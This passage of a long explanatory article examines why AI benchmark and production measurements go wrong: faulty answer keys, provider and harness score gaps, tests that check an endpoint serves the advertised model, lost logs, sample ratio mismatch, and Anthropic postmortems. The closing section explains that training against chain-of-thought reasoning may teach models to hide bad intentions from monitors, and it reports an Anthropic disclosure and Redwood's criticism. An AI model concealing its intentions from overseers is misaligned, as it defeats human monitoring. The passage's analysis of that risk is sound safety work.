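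The statistical flags also miss the errors that Yue and Vance found. If all models fail a question because its key is wrong, their marks don't vary, so the question can't correlate with anything. Looking for questions on which all models disagree with the key catches these errors, while the statistical flags can catch some on which the models disagree with each other, so an audit has good reason to use both.

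To reduce the experts' work further, Truong and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model review the first 100 GSM8K questions. The model received each question, its answer key and several models' answers, and explained any fault it found. About 30 of the questions were invalid, and 98% of o1's flags were correct. More than nine in ten of the faults were grading problems, such as failing to match "15.0" with "15", which are much easier to recognise than a missing assumption in a research-level mathematics problem. The 98% figure also doesn't measure how many faults o1 missed.

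Even a few faulty questions can change a ranking when the best models answer nearly everything correctly, because those questions then cause much of the remaining difference between their scores. About 5% of GSM8K questions were invalid. DeepSeek-R1 had the third-lowest score among the models compared before the earlier revision and the second-highest after it.

### Faults that raise scores

An audit that starts from failures mostly finds faults that lower scores. If a test accepts incomplete work, models will usually pass the task, so no one will select it for review. This may explain why the audit of SWE-bench Verified, which began with tasks that o3 often failed, reported tests that were too strict or checked for unrequested features, but had no separate category for lenient tests. The SWE-Bench Pro filter covered the tests and attempts for every task, and it led reviewers to lenient tests.

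Correcting only the faults that reduce scores can make a benchmark less accurate, as in the earlier example of a lenient grader and a faulty key.

In *From Small to Large*, removing all 125 questions whose flags survived raised every model's accuracy by two to three points, but this rise is no evidence that the audit was right. Of the 125, 65 were questions that no model had answered correctly, and removing such questions raises every score whether or not their keys are wrong. If a model solves 800 of 1,000 questions, deleting 50 that it failed lifts its score from 80% to 84%. Correcting the keys and marking the answers again is a better test of the audit, because a model then gains only if its answer matches the new key.

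An audit can also become circular when a model helps to check a benchmark that it will later be tested on. If the model mainly flags answer keys that differ from its own answers, the corrections will tend to favour that model and similar ones. Human reviewers can limit this bias by solving each problem before they see the model's answer, and auditors can check whether the corrections raise the score of a model from another developer by as much.

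### Sampling the items no one flagged

An audit that reviews only flagged items cannot count the faults in unflagged ones. OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken comes from 286 flagged tasks and implicitly treats the other 445 as sound, so it is closer to a minimum than to a best estimate. Seeing only flagged tasks may also have made the reviewing engineers more inclined to find fault. Mixing in some unflagged tasks without identifying them would test for this.

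*From Small to Large* included such a control. It mixed the suspect questions with 60 others, chosen at random from those all twelve models had solved, and the audit flagged none of the 60. This suggests that the audit raises few false alarms, but it is weaker evidence that the audit misses few errors. With no faults found in 60 questions, the true fault rate among questions all twelve models solved could still be nearly 5% at 95% confidence. The auditor was also a language model, so if all twelve models agreed with a wrong key, it might well have done the same. To find that kind of error, human experts must check the sample, or it must be compared with outside references.

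*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) shows how to estimate how many errors a check has missed. The paper studies a medical question-answering system, but the same method applies to benchmarks. An automated verifier had accepted 14,274 claims. Experts reviewed 100 of them without knowing the verifier's verdicts and found five errors. One claim gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute, while the guideline gives 170.

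The sample deliberately included extra claims that a second AI judge had disputed. Of those, 27.3% were wrong, compared with 2.2% of the randomly chosen ones. Because disputed claims were rarer among all accepted claims than in the sample, the sample's raw error rate of 5% overstated the overall rate. Weighting each group by its size among the accepted claims gave an estimate of 3.2%, or about 452 errors. The 95% interval was wide, from 95 to 963 errors, because the estimate is based on five errors.

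*Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), the paper that introduced MMLU-Redux, used a similar approach for a benchmark. Experts rechecked a sample of questions from different subjects and found errors in more than 9% of them. Errors were concentrated in certain subjects, such as virology, where 57% of the sampled questions had some kind of fault. The estimate for all of MMLU was lower, at 6.49%, because a simple average over the sample would have given too much weight to the worst subjects.

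For SWE-Bench Pro, engineers could review 100 random tasks from the 445 that the filter did not flag. If six were broken, the estimate for the whole group would be

445 × 6/100 = 27 tasks

with a 95% interval of roughly 12 to 56. Adding these to the 249 that the engineers confirmed would raise the broken share from 34% to about 38%. It would also show that the filter had caught about 90% of the broken tasks. If none of the 100 were broken, the team could be fairly confident that the filter had missed no more than about 13.

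To correct a model's score, the auditors should sample its passes and failures separately. Suppose a model passes 400 of 500 tasks. Reviewers examine 50 random failures and find that 15 solutions were actually correct, which suggests 30 wrongful failures among all 100. An audit that stopped there would raise the score from 80% to 86%. But they also examine 50 random passes and find three incomplete solutions, which suggests 24 undeserved passes among all 400. The corrected total is

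400 + 30 − 24 = 406 tasks

or 81.2%. The standard error of this estimate is nearly 3 points, and most of it comes from the passes, because each undeserved pass in the sample stands for eight tasks while each wrongful failure stands for two. With the same 100 reviews, the auditors would get a more precise score by spending about two-thirds of them on passes.

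## Comparing deployed systems and logs that should agree

A team without known correct answers can send the same work through two systems that should give the same result, or count the same events in two places. If the results keep differing by more than chance can explain, at least one is wrong or they measure different things.

One run by each route is rarely enough. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 runs of one unchanged configuration on LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 tool-use tasks. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points, partly because the model grader writes new marking criteria each time. The difference between two runs therefore has a standard deviation of 5.4 × √2 = 7.6 points, so two identical systems would score more than 7.6 points apart about a third of the time. Detecting a real 5-point gap with 80% power would take about 19 runs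 by each route.

Comparing the two routes question by question reduces the noise in the gap between their scores. Suppose both routes receive the same 500 questions, and the first scores 80% and the second 74%. If 40 questions pass only by the first route and 10 pass only by the second, the standard error of the gap is about 1.4 points. It would be about 2.7 points if each route had received a different set of 500 questions. The 40 questions that fail only by the second route are also the best place to look for a cause of the gap.

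### GLM-4.6 at fifteen providers

Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different providers and averaged four runs for each. The widest reported spread was for GLM-4.6, then a new model. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* gives results for 15 providers. Together and Fireworks scored around 80%, while Mancer and AtlasCloud scored below 40%. With 198 questions and four runs, randomness in the answers gives each average a standard error of at most 1.8 points, so chance can't explain a gap of about 40 points.

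Much of the gap came from requests that never produced a complete answer. AtlasCloud and Mancer returned empty or cut-off responses even when the model had not reached its length limit, and Mancer also refused requests for exceeding a rate limit. Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong, so a model that would answer 80% of questions correctly scores 40% if half of its requests fail. Some requests also hit a ten-minute timeout, and occasionally a model repeated part of its answer until it ran out of space.

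In the comparison, Epoch AI reached Fireworks both directly and through OpenRouter, the forwarding service. The rate-limit errors and incomplete responses affected the OpenRouter route, which suggests that the connection between OpenRouter and Fireworks was a source of the trouble, although different rate limits for OpenRouter's customers could have the same effect.

Providers served Qwen3, an established model, noticeably better than GLM-4.6. Epoch AI observes that new models often launch with bugs that engineers fix over time. Early scores are therefore the least reliable, and scores may rise later because engineers fixed the serving system.

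The format of a request can change a model's score. MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, reports that scores on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, differed by 23 points between its own programming interface and the standard one that most providers support.

Different routes to the same score often agree. Epoch AI ran GPT-OSS on GPQA Diamond with different prompts and temperatures and got average scores from 74% to 80%, but repeating the same setup produced as much variation. In a separate comparison, most developers' own GPQA scores were close to Epoch AI's reruns, so the 10-point gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet described earlier is not typical.

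### Harnesses and evaluation libraries

Using different harnesses also produces lasting gaps in scores, such as the gaps of up to 11 and 15 points described earlier, which Epoch AI found by comparing three harnesses. An older gap was larger. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports 33% for DeepSeek R1-0528 with Epoch AI's tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with a harness called Agentless. In Brand and Denain's runs, some models often failed to call the tools correctly, which made the whole attempt fail. Developers also tune their models for some harnesses more than others.

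*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. Part of that gap could come from leaked answers if the two setups gave the agent different access to the web.

Broader comparisons find smaller effects. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 54 benchmarks, running each model in two harnesses. After adjusting for benchmark difficulty, the estimated model effects spanned 0.451 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the harness effects spanned 0.087. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of organising scattered information, the scores of seven of the nine models differed by no more than 2.3 points across harnesses. The largest difference was 5.3 points, for Claude Haiku 4.5. METR's *Measuring time horizon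 using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no advantage for either product over METR's own simpler harnesses.

These results are compatible, because an average over many models and benchmarks can hide a large effect on one combination. Epoch AI found that the choice of harness matters most for weaker models, which fits the result for Haiku. A range of 0.087, or about 9 points, is still wider than many gaps between neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

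A lasting gap between harnesses isn't necessarily an error. Epoch AI recommends using one standard harness to compare models, and leading products such as Claude Code to find out what the best systems can do. The two kinds of score measure different things, and a team makes an error only if it treats them as the same measurement.

Evaluation libraries can differ in the same way. Evaluators have reported MMLU scores of both 63.7% and 48.8% for LLaMA 65B, and *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gap to different evaluation software. *SafetyRepro* (2026) ran one Qwen model through three popular libraries with matching settings and concluded that each library measured something different. One, for example, compared the probabilities the model gave to a fixed list of answers.

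Anyone who moves a benchmark to new software can check for such differences before relying on the new scores. Shi and colleagues moved more than 80 benchmarks to a common framework and ran "parity experiments", in which they tested the same agent and model several times on both the original and the new version. These experiments can show that the move did not change the scores, but they do not detect faults in the original tests or answer key, because the new version reproduces them.

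### Tracing the cause of a gap

A gap between two routes shows only the difference between their biases, so evaluators need further evidence to identify the faulty route. It can be the official one, although evaluators tend to suspect the less official one. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on fourteen benchmarks from HELM, a widely used evaluation suite, and compared each answer's score with the published record. On one reasoning benchmark, the official records for Pythia, an open model, contained empty answers with scores of zero. The local reruns produced real answers with low but non-zero scores, so the published result was the faulty one.

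Other mismatches had benign explanations. On a benchmark about matching product listings, the two runs had no questions in common because the data software returned the rows in a different order before HELM selected its examples. On WikiFact, a test of factual recall, about 92% of the scores agreed, and random sampling of the answers could explain the rest.

Someone with only the average scores could not have told these cases apart. Keeping every prompt, answer and mark makes the comparison possible, but the serving details also matter, and evaluators rarely publish them. Batzner and colleagues collected more than 200,000 results, 98% of which do not identify the platform that ran the model.

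Some faults can be recognised without a reference system. When a model calls a tool, its request must follow a fixed format, and a request that breaks the format is wrong whatever another system returns. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to match the official service for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 model using vLLM, an open-source program for serving models. The official service had produced 1,286 tool calls with no format errors. The engineer's first attempt did far worse, which showed that the fault was in the engineer's setup.

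Moonshot AI now publishes tests for other companies that serve its models. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that users had reported odd benchmark scores for K2 Thinking, many of them caused by wrong sampling settings. The company then found widespread differences between its own service and third-party ones. Its tests first check that a provider enforces the correct settings. They then use competition mathematics problems, whose long answers expose memory and precision faults that short answers hide. Another test, described in EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, replays a fixed set of prompts and checks when and how the model calls tools against the official record. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each.

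The developer's own service is a sensible reference, but it can be faulty, as Anthropic's was for several weeks in 2025. For open models that the developer doesn't host, *Token Arena* (2026) uses the most faithful full-precision provider it can find and labels the result as second-tier. Agreement among many providers can be weak evidence, because several of them may run the same serving program with the same bug. A team that suspects this could run the model's published weights on different software.

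### Testing whether two endpoints serve the same model

An endpoint is an address where a provider serves a model. Statistical tests compare two endpoints by their answers. Comparing them by benchmark score is slow, and two different models can have the same score.

The test in Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collects several answers to each prompt from an endpoint and from a trusted copy of the model. It measures the similarity of two answers by the share of positions at which they have the same character or word fragment, then calculates

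distance = similarity within A + similarity within B − 2 × similarity between A and B

If two answers from the same source match at 40% of positions on average, and two answers from different sources match at 35%, the distance is 0.40 + 0.40 − 2 × 0.35 = 0.10. To check whether chance could produce that distance, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the labels "A" and "B" among the answers and recalculates the distance. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance as large as the real one, the difference is statistically significant.

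With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against altered models, such as ones with compressed weights or hidden watermarks. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models at a stricter 1% significance level and flagged 11, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. One provider's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's published weights by about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

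A large distance doesn't mean the answers are worse. On a coding test, the distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracies. *DiFR* (2025), a study of a related method, also warns that a difference can come from a harmless choice, such as formatting the conversation differently.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that uses much more information from each request. Before a model produces a token (a word fragment), it computes a probability for every possible token, and some providers return the highest of these. The auditor sends the single letter "x", asks for one token of output, and records the logarithms of the returned probabilities. These values vary slightly between identical requests, so the test averages each token's value over repeated requests and compares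 the averages from two endpoints, or from one endpoint at two times.

In experiments with 290 slightly altered models, the method had an AUC of 0.915. AUC is the chance that an altered model produces a larger difference than an unaltered one, so random guessing would score 0.5. Gao and colleagues' test scored 0.670 and a small algebra benchmark scored 0.878. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly tests would cost $0.14 with the method, $146 with Gao and colleagues' test, and $332 with the benchmark.

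Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open models. None of the providers they contacted confirmed what had changed, so nobody knows how many of the changes were real or mattered to users. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter return the probabilities the method needs. The monitor also compares each 24-hour window with the next, so it would miss a provider that had served the wrong model since the first day. Comparing the endpoint with a trusted local copy would avoid this problem, but the comparison would need to allow for differences in hardware and software.

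Honest providers also choose different temperatures, discourage repetition to different degrees, and may add their own instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's request. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added system prompts to unchanged models, and Gao and colleagues' test wrongly reported a different model 67% of the time. Wang and colleagues' own test offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendar programs, and compares which ones it picks. Added prompts affect these choices less than they affect wording, and the test's false-alarm rate was 7%.

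A hidden system prompt can change a benchmark score even when the model is genuine, so an evaluator may still want to detect one. Token counts can help. If a request contains 10 tokens and the provider reports 60 input tokens, something has probably added text. Where Wang and colleagues' test disagreed with Gao and colleagues' on commercial endpoints, Wang's group used these counts as independent evidence and found them consistent with added prompts.

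A provider could also send only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports that two earlier tests, including Gao and colleagues', lost all power to detect a 10% substitution in 200 requests once they were adjusted to allow for legitimate differences in settings. Its new method calculates how surprising each answer would be if it came from the advertised model. Legitimate differences in settings tend to make all the answers more or less surprising together, so the method finds the temperature that best removes this common shift and then counts the answers that remain very surprising.

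| Test | Evidence | Detection | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Wording of answers | 77.4% median power against altered models | 5% by design, but 67% with added system prompts | Under $1 per audit |
| Chauvin and colleagues | Probabilities of one token | AUC of 0.915 for small changes | Depends on the chosen limit | $0.14 a year for hourly tests |
| Wang and colleagues | Choice between equivalent tools | All 630 pairs of different models | 7% with added system prompts | 1,000 tool choices per endpoint |
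| *API-TAIL* | Number of surprising answers | At least 69% power against 10% substitution in 13 of 16 settings | At most 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints | Under $0.16 and 2–8 minutes of local computing |

The detection figures come from tasks of different difficulty, so they can't be used to rank the methods. In one of the three settings where *API-TAIL* did worse, the substitute was the previous version of the same model. The test never detected it when it answered 10% of the requests, and detected it 7% of the time when it answered 25%. Such a substitution might have little effect on a benchmark score. If the substitute scores 20 points lower than the original model and answers 10% of the requests, the overall score falls by 2 points.

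Passing the test is limited evidence that the endpoint is faithful. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied Gao and colleagues' test to unofficial resellers, notes that the test covers only the prompts in the sample. A provider could handle short questions correctly and still cut off long answers.

### How lost records change a success rate

Similar comparisons can reveal missing records in a log. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 sessions and 70% succeed. The logging system loses 2% of the success records and 12% of the failure records, perhaps because a crash destroys records the program has not yet sent.

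| | Actual | Logged |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 700,000 | 686,000 |
| Failures | 300,000 | 264,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 950,000 |
| Success rate | 70.0% | 72.2% |

If both kinds of record had the same 5% loss, the log would still give 70%. The error comes from the difference between the two loss rates. With a true success rate p, and losses of a for successes and b for failures,

logged rate = p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − b)]

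The error stays the same as long as p, a and b do. If they change, the logged rate can move in a misleading direction. For example, if crashes became a larger share of the failures and the loss of failure records rose to 30%, the logged success rate would rise to 76.6% even though just as many sessions were failing as before.

A team that knows how many records are missing can put limits on the true success rate. With 50,000 of 1,000,000 records missing, the rate would be 68.6% if all the missing sessions had failed and 73.6% if all had succeeded. To narrow that range, the team has to learn which records disappear.

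### Checks for missing records

Four common checks each provide a count that the log should match.

| Check | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence numbers | Each program numbers its records, so a gap reveals a loss | Records lost after the last one that arrived; programs that never report |
| Heartbeats | Each program sends a record at fixed intervals, even when nothing has happened | Losses that affect only other kinds of record |
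| Synthetic events | The team sends a known number of artificial events and counts how many arrive | Losses that affect only real events |
| Reconciliation | The team compares the log with an independent total, such as a bill | Losses hidden by duplicates; errors that affect both totals |

Sequence numbers reveal when the network drops records in the middle of a session. If records 1 to 57 and 59 to 80 arrive, record 58 is missing. But if a program crashes after record 80, its log looks just like that of a program that finished normally. Heartbeats help because they stop when the program crashes. The program can also send a record at the start and end of each session. The team should then count sessions with no end record as unfinished, since leaving them out would remove many of the failures.

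The team can measure the loss rates directly by sending synthetic events. Suppose it sends 5,000 successes and 5,000 failures, and 4,900 of the successes and 4,400 of the failures arrive. The estimated losses are then 2% and 12%. The corrected counts are 686,000 / 0.98 = 700,000 successes and 264,000 / 0.88 = 300,000 failures, which gives the true success rate of 70%.

That correction works only if records of artificial failures go missing as often as records of real ones. A healthy program that sends a record marked "failure" will probably deliver it, but a program that runs out of memory may deliver nothing. For a realistic test, the team has to deliberately crash some sessions. It also has to label the artificial records so that they aren't counted in the real success rate.

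Reconciliation compares a team's log with a total kept by someone else who has a reason to get it right. If a model provider bills for 1,000,000 requests and the team's log contains 950,000, the team should find out what happened to the other 50,000. The difference may be harmless. For example, the provider may bill for automatic retries that the log combines into one request, or close its day in a different time zone. Equal totals can also mislead, because 50,000 duplicate records would hide 50,000 lost ones. The team can detect both errors by giving each request a unique identifier and matching its log to the provider's records one by one.

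The bill can also be wrong. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) develops a statistical audit to detect providers that misreport how many tokens they produced. If the log and the bill take their counts from the same program, comparing them will not reveal a mistake in that program.

### A/A tests and sample ratio mismatch

Companies often evaluate a change with an A/B test, which randomly assigns some users to the new version and the rest to the old one. An A/A test gives both groups the same version, so any lasting difference between them must come from the assignment, the logging or the analysis. Entering the same model twice in a benchmark is the offline equivalent.

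A team that runs 200 A/A tests at the 5% level should expect about 10 to show a significant difference by chance, with a standard deviation of about 3. A count of 24 would suggest that its formula underestimates the noise, perhaps because it treats many sessions by the same user as independent. If the same group keeps coming out ahead, bias is a more likely cause. A team can easily run hundreds of A/A tests by splitting old data at random, but those tests check only the analysis, not the live systems that assign users and record what they do.

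The size of the groups provides another check. A sample ratio mismatch is a difference between the planned and the observed split that is too large for chance. Suppose an even split of 100,000 users produces logs for 50,600 users in group A and 49,400 in group B. The expected count is 50,000 for each, so

χ² = 600²/50,000 + 600²/50,000 = 14.4

A correct random split would give a χ² at least this large only about 0.015% of the time (p ≈ 0.00015), so something is almost certainly wrong. With 1,000 users and the same proportions, χ² would be 0.144, which is ordinary for a correct split. Spotify's *What is a Sample Ratio Mismatch?* likewise explains that waiting for more users makes a mismatch clearer if its cause is systematic.

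Even a split of 50.6% to 49.4% can bias a comparison, because the missing users are often unlike the rest. Suppose both groups started with 50,600 users and a true success rate of 70%, and the log lost 1,200 users from group B, all of whom had failed sessions. Group B's logged success rate would be 35,420 / 49,400 = 71.7%. The new version would appear to be 1.7 points better, nearly six standard errors from zero, even though the true success rates were equal.

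Microsoft reports a sample ratio mismatch in about 6% of its A/B tests, and says LinkedIn once had a rate of about 10% among tests that analyse only users who meet some condition. At a strict threshold, chance would explain few of these. Amplitude, which makes A/B testing software, checks for mismatches at the 1% level, using a method that allows for repeated checks as data arrive. The Microsoft and LinkedIn rates come from large companies with dedicated experimentation teams, so they may not apply elsewhere, and they include only detected mismatches.

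Microsoft explains that a mismatch is a symptom with many possible causes. In one of its examples, a bug in 2020 gave some users duplicate device identifiers. Engineers fixed the bug and gave those users new identifiers, and a few days later an A/B test raised a mismatch alert. Microsoft assigns users to groups by device identifier, so a new identifier can move someone to the other group during a test.

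Spotify advises teams to first check the filters that remove automated traffic, the number of records arriving from each group, and other tests running at the same time. It advises against reweighting the groups to restore the planned split. In the example, counting each remaining user in group B slightly more would restore the total of 50,600, but the success rate would still be 71.7%, because reweighting doesn't recover the missing failures.

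Group sizes can match the plan even when data has been lost. If both groups lose 12% of their failures, their sizes stay equal and both success rates are too high. A loss from only one group can also go undetected. With 50,000 users in each group and a 1% significance level, a test of group sizes has only about an even chance of detecting the loss of 815 users from one group. If all 815 had failed sessions, that group's measured success rate would rise from 70% to 71.2%, a false improvement of about four standard errors.

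## Case reports of errors that lasted weeks or months

An average over all users can hide a serious fault that affects only a few of them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published detailed accounts of several faults that its regular tests missed, some of which lasted weeks.

### Three faults in August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults that made Claude's answers worse.

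| Fault | Dates | What it affected |
|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | From 5 August; the fix reached all platforms between 4 and 18 September | 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted output | 25 August to 2 September | Some answers from Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 |
| Compiler fault | From 25–26 August to 4 September (Haiku 3.5) and 12 September (Opus 3) | Confirmed for Haiku 3.5, suspected for Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 |

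The misrouted requests went to servers that Anthropic had configured for a coming version of Sonnet 4 with a million-token context window. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change began sending many more short requests to those servers, and the share of misrouted requests peaked two days later. The routing was "sticky", so once the wrong server had answered a user, it would probably answer the follow-up messages too. Some people therefore got one bad answer after another while others noticed nothing. About 30% of Claude Code users during this period had at least one misrouted message.

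The corrupted output came from a faulty setting that occasionally assigned a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. An answer in English might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error.

The compiler fault was in a shortcut that Claude's software used to quickly find the most probable candidates for each token. With certain settings, the shortcut returned completely wrong results. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared, and its engineers added a workaround. They removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding the faulty shortcut, so removing it made the answers worse. The same prompt could then work on one request and fail on the next, and the fault could change when engineers turned on their debugging tools.

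Before releasing changes, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance checks, tests the system by hand, and gives the new version to a small group of users. These checks did not detect the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

User complaints revealed the faults. The complaints began in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August because they had persisted and become more frequent. To see why the early signal was weak, suppose that 2% of people with normal service complain, and 10% of people with misrouted requests do. If the fault affects 0.8% of people, the complaint rate rises from 2% to 2.06%. If it affects 16%, the rate rises to 3.3%,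 which is much easier to notice. Complaints spiked on 29 August, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with that day's routing change. Some complaints from early August may have been unrelated to the fault.

Anthropic's service did get worse in this case, and its tests failed to measure the decline. For any outside team testing the model itself, the decline was a measurement error.

### How an average dilutes a fault

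Anthropic did not publish how much worse the misrouted answers were. Assume that a model normally solves 80% of tasks, and that misrouting lowers this to 60%. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the average falls by

0.008 × 20 = 0.16 points

The score on a 1,000-question test has a standard error of about 1.3 points, eight times as large as the fall. Detecting the fall with 80% power would take about 490,000 questions, even if the team knew the normal score exactly. Plotting nightly scores on a CUSUM chart would hardly help, since it takes an average of 139 readings to detect a shift twice as large as the fall.

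Testing each group of servers separately removes the dilution:

| Test | Expected gap | Standard error | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 questions to the whole service, 0.8% misrouted | 0.16 points | 1.3 points | 0.1 |
| 1,000 questions to the whole service, 16% misrouted | 3.2 points | 1.3 points | 2.5 |
| 1,000 questions to each group of servers | 20 points | 2.0 points | 10 |
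| 100 questions to each group of servers | 20 points | 6.3 points | 3.2 |

Even 100 questions per group would give the team nearly a 90% chance of detecting the fault at the 5% significance level. A test of the whole service during the worst hour would have only about a one-in-three chance of exceeding a three-standard-error limit.

It is hard to know how to divide the service into groups for testing. To catch this fault, the team would have had to send ordinary short questions to servers meant for long documents. Other faults might affect one type of chip, one region or one software version, and testing every possible group takes more questions and produces more false alarms.

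A log of each request's length and the type of server that handled it could reveal the misrouting without any test questions, even if the answers were no worse. No short requests should appear on long-document servers. At the initial rate of misrouting, a random sample of 1,000 records would contain about eight of them, and almost certainly at least one.

Anthropic responded with evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the live system. This is a clear improvement because such tests pass through the same routing as users' requests. But a fault that affects 0.8% of requests would still be indistinguishable from noise if the team looked only at the tests' overall average.

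### Three changes in March and April 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces another series of complaints to three changes in its coding agent and related products. Customers who called the models directly through its API were unaffected.

| Change | Dates | Who it affected | Earlier checks | What revealed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | 4 March to 7 April | Users who kept the default | Internal tests showed slightly worse results and much shorter waits | User complaints |
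| Caching bug | 26 March to 10 April | Users who returned to a session after more than an hour | Code reviews, automated tests and staff use | User complaints and an investigation |
| Limits on the length of replies | 16 to 20 April | Claude Code users | Several weeks of internal tests | A broader set of evaluations |

Anthropic did not say what percentage of traffic the changes affected. As in 2025, the changes reached different users at different times, so their combined effect looked like a general, inconsistent decline.

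Anthropic deliberately lowered the default effort setting to medium, and told users about it, because at high effort Claude sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. Anthropic's tests had already detected a small loss of quality. Users complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and most stayed on medium even after the company made the setting easier to find. The tests may have understated the loss, or users may have minded it more than Anthropic had expected. An outside evaluator who always used the default would have seen a real change in the product but might have attributed it to the model.

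Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning so that the model can see why it made each edit. To make old sessions cheaper to resume, engineers wrote code to clear most of this reasoning once if a user had been away for more than an hour. Because of the caching bug, the code cleared it again on every later turn. Claude kept working, but with less and less record of its reasons, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.

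A benchmark task that runs without an hour's pause never triggers this bug, so adding more questions won't reveal it. To catch it, a test has to leave a session idle that long, resume it, and check over several turns that the reasoning produced after the pause is still there.

Anthropic's employees use Claude Code themselves but didn't notice the bug, partly because some of them were using a version for testing new features instead of the public one. An internal experiment with message queues also made the bug harder to reproduce. A separate change to the way Claude Code displays reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the public version. Anthropic has since said that more of its staff will use the exact public version.

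The bug also stopped the system from reusing work it had stored from earlier turns, because clearing the reasoning changed the text that the program sent on each turn. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. A chart of how often resumed sessions reused stored work might therefore have revealed the fault without anyone judging the quality of answers.

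Finding and confirming the cause took over a week. Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not. A test on one known bug is little evidence of how many other bugs either model would catch, or how often either would raise a false alarm.

The last change added an instruction to limit text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of tests showed no decline. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the instructions to measure each line's effect and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

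Running more evaluations also produces more false alarms, but chance is a less likely explanation here because both models had the same drop. If the drop was from 80% to 77%, detecting it with 80% power would require about 2,900 questions per version, using fresh questions for each, so a smaller test could easily have missed it. All three changes altered the product itself. Anthropic's tests before release measured a small loss from the lower effort setting but missed the decline from the other two changes.

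### Reasoning exposed to the reward function

An error in training can also bias later measurements. Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer, and safety researchers read it for signs that a model intends to cheat or deceive. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out of the text but still have them. Researchers who relied on the chain of thought would then systematically underestimate misbehaviour.

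Developers therefore try to keep the chain of thought away from the reward function, the code that scores a model's attempts in reinforcement learning and so determines which behaviour training strengthens. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, discloses that a technical error gave reward code access to the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes. The affected tasks involved using graphical interfaces, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. It must have begun before Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, and Anthropic disclosed it on 7 April.

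The passage disclosing the error does not explain how staff found it. Anthropic checks training tasks in advance, mainly for ways to earn a reward without doing the work and for mismatches between the instructions and the reward. A task can pass both checks and still expose the reasoning.

Exposure did not necessarily change the scores, because a program that only checks whether a spreadsheet contains the right total would ignore the reasoning. In some cases, however, the reasoning also reached preference models, which are trained to judge how good a response is. Anthropic accepts that this would have put some pressure on the reasoning, but says it does not know whether the effect was significant. Comparing Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6 can't settle the question, because the error affected both models and part of its effect would cancel out.

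Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised Anthropic in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT stands for chain of thought). Redwood notes that another error had already exposed some of Opus 4.6's reasoning, in fewer than 0.01% of samples and mostly near the end of training. The reasoning of the older Opus 4 had also been exposed, apparently because Anthropic's priorities were unclear. Redwood argues that after finding one such error, Anthropic should have changed its procedures to prevent the next.

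One of the two practical checks in the criticism is to read 100 random samples of exactly what the reward function receives. If 8% of all samples contain the reasoning, the chance that none of the 100 do is about 0.02%. The check works only if the reader knows that the reasoning should not be there. For an error that affects 0.01% of samples, reading 100 would have a 1% chance of revealing it, and a 95% chance would require reading about 30,000.

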